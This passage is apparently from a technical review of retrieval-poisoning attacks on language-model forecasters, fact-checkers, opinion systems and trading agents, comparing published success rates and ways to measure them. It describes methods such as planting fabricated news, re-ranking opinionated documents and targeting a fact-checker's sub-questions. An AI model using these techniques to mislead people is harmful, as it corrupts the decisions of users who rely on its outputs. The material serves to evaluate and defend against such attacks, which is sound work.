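The researchers conclude that accuracy no longer usefully measures harm, because the attacked forecaster is now right mostly when the attacker is. Their separate accuracy figures for right and wrong articles are far more informative than the average, but they mainly show how often the forecasts followed the article. A forecast can go in only two directions, so one that follows the article is right only when the article is. Accuracy was 86% where the article was right and 15% where it was wrong, which means the forecasts followed the article at almost the same rate in both cases, 86% and about 85%.

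If $r$ is the share of articles whose direction turns out right and $F$ is the share of forecasts that follow their article, then

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = rF + (1-r)(1-F)$$

This assumes that forecasts follow right and wrong articles equally often, as they nearly did here. When $r$ is one half, attacked accuracy is 50% however persuasive the articles are. In the stock test, the attacker and the clean forecasts were each right about half the time, so the attack could hardly change average accuracy.

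Average accuracy should be more useful on the study's market questions because the attacker usually pushed against the market price, which is normally a fair guide to the outcome. If the attacker were right 20% of the time and 85% of forecasts followed the article, accuracy would be 29%. The published accuracy figures cover stock questions, so they don't test this.

A second set of stock questions, from ForecastBench, gave similar results. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% where the article was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% where it was right. Overall accuracy went from 55% to 56%.

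### Which scores to report

*One Fabrication Is Enough* scores its market questions mainly by which side of 0.5 the forecast falls on. Neither its main text nor its extended-results appendix gives an average probability shift or a Brier score for these questions. Its 74% reversal rate could therefore describe forecasts that moved from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.10 to 0.90, which would matter very differently to a bettor. The researchers plan to release their result tables, which may allow others to calculate the shifts.

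A study is most useful if it publishes the clean and attacked forecasts for every question, along with the direction in which the attacker tried to move the forecast, the market price and the outcome. Readers can then calculate whichever score suits their purpose. A summary should include several scores, because each misses something that another captures.

| Score | Reason to include it | Details to give with it |
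|---|---|---|
| Average probability shift | Credits partial movement and needs no outcomes | The placebo's shift, and separate figures for attacks towards "yes" and "no" |
| Median log-odds shift | Measures the strength of the push from any starting forecast | How the tester handled forecasts of 0 and 1 |
| Reversal rate | Allows comparison with earlier studies | The number of opposing forecasts, and how many started near 0.5 |
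| Changed decisions or loss to a user | Shows the practical consequences | The threshold or price, and the rule for sizing bets |
| Brier change | Shows the effect on forecast quality | Separate figures by the attacker's direction and by outcome |

The average probability shift is the best headline figure because it directly measures what the attacker wants. When clean forecasts are mostly close to 0 or 1, the log-odds shift should be just as prominent, because even a strong attack may change the probability only slightly.

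Comparisons between forecasters should use the same questions. Jenkins and Cardei found that differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in final Brier scores in their main test, and differences between models for only 0.5%. The second figure is uncertain because they tested only seven models, but changing the questions could easily affect scores more than a real difference between two forecasters. Two forecasters may also give different clean forecasts on the same question, so a tester should also compare their shifts on questions where their clean forecasts were about the same.

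## Judging whether a factoid success rate applies to a forecaster

Suppose a model accepts a planted claim in 90% of runs, and a forecaster built on that model starts from a probability of 0.10. If the claim has a likelihood ratio of 12, like the genuine merger report in the earlier example, the forecasts in those runs rise to 0.57, so 90% of all forecasts reverse. If the ratio is 2, they rise only to 0.18 and none reverses, even though the model accepts the claim just as often.

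| Likelihood ratio of the claim | Forecast in runs that accept it | Forecasts reversed | Average shift over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.57 | 90% | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 90% | 0.60 |

The average shift grows steadily with the strength of the claim, but the reversal rate jumps from 0% to 90% once the ratio passes 9. The reversal rate also depends on the starting forecasts. If half of them were 0.40 instead of 0.10, a claim with a ratio of 2 would reverse 45% of all the forecasts.

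All this can be ignored in a factoid study because the planted claim is the answer. A model that accepts a false claim about who composed a musical needs no further inference to answer the question, whereas a forecaster that accepts a report of merger talks still has to judge how often such talks lead to a merger.

A low success rate can be just as misleading. Suppose a model gives a planted claim a 40% chance of being true. Asked a factual question, it still gives the true answer, because that is more probable, and the attack scores zero. Now suppose a forecaster has the same doubts about a merger report. It would forecast 0.57 if the report were true and, to keep the example simple, 0.10 if it were false. Its forecast should be

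$$0.4 \times 0.57 + 0.6 \times 0.10 \approx 0.29$$

The attacker has gained 19 percentage points from a level of belief that would have counted as complete failure in a factoid test.

### Questions to ask of a published rate

| Question | Typical factoid test | Typical forecaster | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planted claim answer the question? | Yes | No, it is only evidence | Harder to move |
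| Does a base rate hold the answer in place? | No | Yes | Harder to reverse if the event is improbable |
| How many genuine texts does the model read? | None to four | Four to a few hundred | Harder to move |
| Does the system average several runs? | No | Often | Harder to move if some runs miss the article |
| How far away is the outcome? | Already known | Days to years | Harder to move at long range |
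| Does the model or the archive hold the true answer? | Usually | No | Easier to move |
| Can the model check the claim? | Often, against other texts | Rarely, if the event is recent | Easier to move |
| Does partial movement count? | No | Yes | Easier for the attacker to gain something |

A base rate protects a forecast from planted reports only if the forecaster gives it enough weight. In three cases that Lu and Zhang describe, the attacked forecaster described the planted reports as "recent confirmed developments" in its reasoning and explicitly discounted the base rate. It also made large errors on some genuine news, such as a reported letter of apology from Zelensky to Trump. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats anything on topic as strong evidence. A starting forecast of 0.10 offers little protection if the model updates on a weak report as though its likelihood ratio were 50.

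Genuine texts help most when they bear on the planted claim. Ten articles about a company's new products don't contradict a planted report of merger talks, though they do make it a smaller part of what the model reads. The forecasting studies only partly support the other two sources of resistance, averaging and long horizons. Averaging did little when every run had read the article, and the evidence on long horizons comes from 37 stocks.

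Forecasting models mostly can't check a false claim against a memorised answer. GPT-4 could attribute a false claim about *The Phantom of the Opera* to an alternate universe because it knew who had written the music, but it can't know who will win next year's election. This difference may matter less than it appears, since *One Fabrication Is Enough* cites earlier research in which models tended to follow coherent retrieved text even when it conflicted with what they had memorised.

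Checking a claim against other sources is also harder for a forecaster. A search could find many pages that contradict a false statement about a past election, but it may find none that contradict an invented lawsuit said to have been filed yesterday. In that case, the only warning sign is that no other outlet has reported the lawsuit, which is also true of a genuine exclusive.

### The case that factoid rates overstate the danger

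To change a forecast, an attacker needs the search to find the planted article, the model to accept it, and the claim to be strong enough to move the probability. The best-known factoid tests remove most of these obstacles by planting five texts that state the false answer, when the model's context has room for only five.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, planting one article raised the reversal rate on stock questions by only about 8 percentage points with a single hybrid search, because the search usually missed the article. Applying *PoisonedRAG*'s 90% factoid success rate to these questions would overestimate the effect more than tenfold. On market questions, the article raised the reversal rate by 19 points, still far below 90.

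A planted report may also lose its effect on a forecast within days. A forecaster that runs every day will soon retrieve a denial or find no follow-up coverage, whereas a false answer about a past event can stay in an archive indefinitely. A brief effect may still be enough for a trader, who needs the price to move for only a few minutes. The two main forecasting studies don't show how quickly the effect fades, because they compare clean and attacked forecasts made on the same date.

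### The case that they understate it

The result changes when the tests are compared at the same share of planted text, with the attack succeeding more often on forecasts than on factual questions. When *PoisonedRAG* limited the attacker to one of the five texts that the model read, the attack succeeded on 44% to 54% of factual questions. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, one article among five reversed 82% of opposing stock forecasts and 74% of opposing market forecasts. Subtracting the noise floors of 17% and 5% leaves 65 and 69 percentage points.

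This comparison is a reason not to assume that a model will resist a planted article better when it is making a forecast, but it doesn't prove that forecasts are easier to move. The models are years apart, the forecasting researchers put their article at the top of the context, and CorruptRAG reached 84% to 98% on factual questions with a single text of a different kind. A forecast also has only two sides, whereas a factoid attack must produce one particular wrong answer out of many.

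The argument is stronger for systems that search widely. The AIA and Grok designs found the planted article in about nine out of ten runs, so they lose much of the protection that a poor search provides. Every rate in this comparison also excludes partial gains.

Three kinds of system fall between a factual question-answerer and a forecaster, and each has some of the features in the table. Attacks on these systems partly test both arguments.

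### Opinion questions

Questions such as whether people should become vegetarian have no settled answer, and a system can lean one way without fully committing. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 30 such topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against controversial proposals. Their attacker alters three to ten documents that already argue for the target side so that the search ranks them higher, without inventing any facts. The system reads the three top-ranked documents, and another language model judges whether its reply supports the proposal, opposes it or stays neutral.

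Across four search models and three language models, the attack changed the opinion on 30% to 57% of topics. When the researchers asked a clean system the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of the opinions changed. They also ran *PoisonedRAG*'s method on these topics with Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 57% of topics when the target was support and 67% when it was opposition, which is 23 to 33 points below its usual 90% on factual questions.

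That drop favours the view that factoid rates overstate the danger, but the test covered only 30 topics, so the margin of error is about 17 points either way. The paper also reports both 53% and 63% for what appears to be the same test of its own attack, a difference of three topics. It defines success only as the share of replies that the attack manipulated. If topics on which the system already took the target side count as failures, this rate is lower than a reversal rate would be.

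*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) uses a graded score, which is closer to a probability shift. Each reply scores 0 for opposing the proposal, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting it. GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions on each of more than 80 topics, and the attack altered the five least relevant documents on the target side. Scores changed by about 0.49 on average under attack and by about 0.24 without one. About half the change under attack was therefore noise, and the remaining 0.25 is an eighth of the scale.

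These averages ignore direction, so a reply that moved away from the attacker's side also counts as movement. Subtracting one such average from another can also understate a real effect. Suppose an attack raises every score by 0.3 while random variation adds or subtracts 0.2. The changes are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. Subtracting the noise of 0.2 leaves only 0.1, a third of the true effect. A forecasting test avoids both problems by counting shifts toward the attacker's side as positive and shifts away as negative before averaging.

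The same study shows why partial movement matters to people who read the answers. It had 27 students use a clean system and 27 use an attacked one, then asked for their views on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). On whether humans should colonise space, the average was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the attacked group. Both averages are on the side of support, so a measure that counted only changes of side would miss the difference.

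Tests with opinion attacks suggest that results for defences on factual questions may not carry over either. RobustRAG, a defence designed for factual questions, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the success rate of the FlippedRAG attack from 63% to 40% for one target side, but only from 53% to 47% for the other. Chen and colleagues note that these reduced rates are still much higher than those RobustRAG's developers reported for factual questions. They attribute the difference to factoid attacks relying on one specific wrong answer, while an opinionated document contains many phrases that support the same side.

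Lu and Zhang tried a similar defence on plain Qwen. The model made one forecast from each article, and the system took the median as its final answer. With this defence, one planted article reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, close to the noise floor and far below the 56% without it. Five planted articles reversed 52%, because most of the forecasts then came from planted articles.

### Fact-checkers that read genuine evidence

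An automated fact-checker searches for evidence about a claim and decides whether that evidence supports or refutes it. Unlike a forecaster, it can usually find texts that address the claim directly. Attacks on fact-checkers therefore show how much genuine evidence helps when the truth is available.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used four collections of general, scientific, medical and climate claims. From each they took 50 claims that the clean system had supported and 50 that it had refuted, and tried to reverse each verdict with one to five planted passages. They also adapted *PoisonedRAG*'s attack to this task. The table gives both attacks' success rates against GPT-4o when it read ten passages.

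| Claims | *PoisonedRAG* method, one planted | *PoisonedRAG* method, five planted | ADMIT, one planted | ADMIT, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (FEVER) | 19% | 49% | 44% | 63% |
| Medical (HealthVer) | 22% | 43% | 21% | 59% |
| Scientific (SciFact) | 28% | 75% | 48% | 82% |
| Climate (Climate-FEVER) | 37% | 62% | 40% | 67% |

With one planted passage in ten, the *PoisonedRAG* method reversed 19% to 37% of verdicts. This is roughly in line with the method's own dilution test, where the attack succeeded 41% of the time with planted texts making up a tenth of the context. Genuine evidence clearly protects the model. But ADMIT, which tests its passages against similar evidence beforehand, more than doubled the success rate on general claims with the same single passage, so an attacker can do better than the older method's low rate.

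ADMIT's headline success rate has the same weakness as *PoisonedRAG*'s. The attack planted five passages and the context held only five, which left almost no room for genuine evidence. It succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of model. When the context held ten passages, the success rate fell to between 65% and 80%.

None of these rates count partial movement. A fact-checker can also answer that it doesn't have enough information, and Wu and colleagues count that as a failed attack. For a forecaster, going from "supported" to "not enough information" would be like dropping from 0.90 to about 0.50, which is most of what an attacker might want. Wu and colleagues report that success rises more steadily with the number of planted passages when these answers count as successes, so some of the attacks counted as failures did change the verdict.

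More elaborate systems split a claim into sub-questions, search for each and combine the findings, much as some forecasters do. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two of these systems, DEFAME and InFact, on claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. One claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted text confirming that he wrote it addresses the claim as a whole, but a sub-question about who first published the story leads to a satirical website. Splitting the claim makes the system less likely to find the planted text, and can show that the claim is false even if the system finds it.

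The protection weakened once the planted texts addressed the sub-questions too. He et al. report success rates 8.9% to 21.2% higher than *PoisonedRAG*'s, and their attack matched *PoisonedRAG*'s rate with about a sixteenth to an eighth as many texts. Part of the gain came from reading the explanations the fact-checker publishes with its verdicts. Forecasters that publish their reasoning may help attackers in the same way.

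Splitting the task made planted text harder to find here, whereas the forecasting agents' many searches made it easier, probably because the texts differ. A *PoisonedRAG* text repeats one narrow claim, while a news report of an invented event can match many queries about a company or an election. A forecaster's sub-questions may still offer some protection, but only if one of them leads to evidence that contradicts the report. Unlike the Connery story, an invented report of merger talks may have no traceable origin.

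### Trading agents

A trading agent reads the news and chooses an action, so it is much like a forecaster whose user acts at a threshold. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could buy, sell or hold Bitcoin each day for 60 days in March and April 2023. The attacker added altered versions of genuine news stories to the agent's sources and learned from earlier days which kinds of change had worked.

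*One Fabrication Is Enough* reports that the agent retrieved misinformation far more often than the misinformation changed its decisions. Altered stories made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but only 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%) changed. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that factoid rates overstate the danger, because the 69% is a share of retrieved items and the 26.67% is a share of days. If at least one altered story reached the agent every day, exposure in this report's sense was 100%. Dividing 27 by 69 would not give the chance that an altered story changes a decision once the agent has read it.

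Even the 27% is uncertain. The researchers report no second clean run, and they count a change in either direction, so random variation may account for some of the 16 changed decisions. The agent also remembers earlier news and its own decisions, so one changed decision can lead to others later. The attack altered the agent's instructions as well as its news, which someone who can only publish articles couldn't do, and without the altered instructions, 14 decisions changed.

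The low rate could also reflect weak evidence or a coarse measure. A small change to one story may have little bearing on tomorrow's Bitcoin price, especially when the agent can also see recent prices. An agent that became somewhat less confident but still chose to hold would count as unaffected. When Liu and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of past price patterns, 11 decisions changed. The summary also lowered the altered stories' share of what the agent retrieved to 42%, so it isn't clear how much of the protection came from better judgment.

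The agent's profits did not reflect the harm done by the attacks. It gained 23.5% over the 60 days with clean news, 22.3% under the main attack, and 52.7% under an attack adapted from a general-purpose method, which changed 10 decisions. With one asset over two months, a few lucky trades can outweigh all the other trades.

*Sell Me This Stock*, a study of financial advice, found much higher rates. The study replayed 23-turn conversations with eight language models, once with clean data from the agent's tools and once with manipulated data. With manipulated data, the agents made recommendations that didn't match the client's risk level in 65% to 99% of turns, and 80% of the risk scores they cited matched the false value exactly. This manipulation is closer to a factoid attack, because the false score comes from a tool the agent relies on and bears directly on the recommendation. A trading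 agent that reads an altered story still has to work out what it means for the price. This difference fits the example at the start of this section, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that it caused the gap in rates.

### What to reuse, measure again and refuse to infer

Neither argument holds for forecasters in general. If a system searches once, reads mostly genuine news and starts from a low probability, a factoid success rate measured with a context full of planted text will probably overstate how many of its forecasts reverse. If a system searches widely and starts near 0.5, the share of forecasts that reverse could be close to that rate, or higher than a factoid rate measured with only one planted text.

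A factoid study can still help in planning a test. For a system that makes a single forecast, a rough estimate is

$$\text{average shift} \approx E \times A \times (f - c)$$

where $E$ is exposure, $A$ is the share of exposed runs that accept the claim, $c$ is the clean forecast and $f$ is the forecast that the claim would justify if true. Take an acceptance rate of 90%, a clean forecast of 0.20 and a claim with a likelihood ratio of 5, which would justify 0.56. With 15% exposure the average shift is about 0.05, and with 90% exposure it is about 0.29. The formula treats runs that don't accept the claim as unmoved and assumes that the others respond correctly, so a forecaster that half-believes reports or overreacts to them will move further.

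A tester or reader can then proceed in this order:

1. Find out how many texts the attacker planted and how many genuine ones the model read beside them. Set aside any rate from a context that held almost nothing but planted text. If the study reports results for one text among several, start from those.
2. Separate finding from following. The share of planted texts that the search found can be reused only for the same search program, a similar collection and similar texts. The share of exposed runs that gave the target answer can serve as a first guess at $A$, but only for the same model.
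3. Reuse the study's methods where they fit. These include fixing the questions and targets in advance, checking an automatic scorer against human readers and testing planted texts that meet only one of the two conditions.
4. Grade the planted articles for strength, using readers who haven't seen the forecasts. A factoid study has nothing to offer here, because its claims are the answers.
5. Measure exposure again in the forecaster's own archive, for each agent if there are several.
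6. Run the forecaster clean twice, then with a placebo and then with the attack, and report the shift as well as the reversal rate.
7. Test any defence again on forecasts, with one planted article and with several.

A factoid success rate of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of forecasts will reverse or that probabilities will rise by 90 points. Nor does a rate near zero mean that a forecaster is safe, because the model may have become less certain on every question without changing its answers. A model that resists false facts better than another may still be easier to sway on a claim about an event that neither can check. A success rate also can't be used to estimate how much money a user would lose, because that depends on prices and thresholds that factoid studies don't include.

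Success rates measured on forecasters also vary by subject, so a reader should be almost as careful with them. When the Grok design in *One Fabrication Is Enough* ran its own searches, the planted article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts on politics, 57% on economic releases and 26% on sports.
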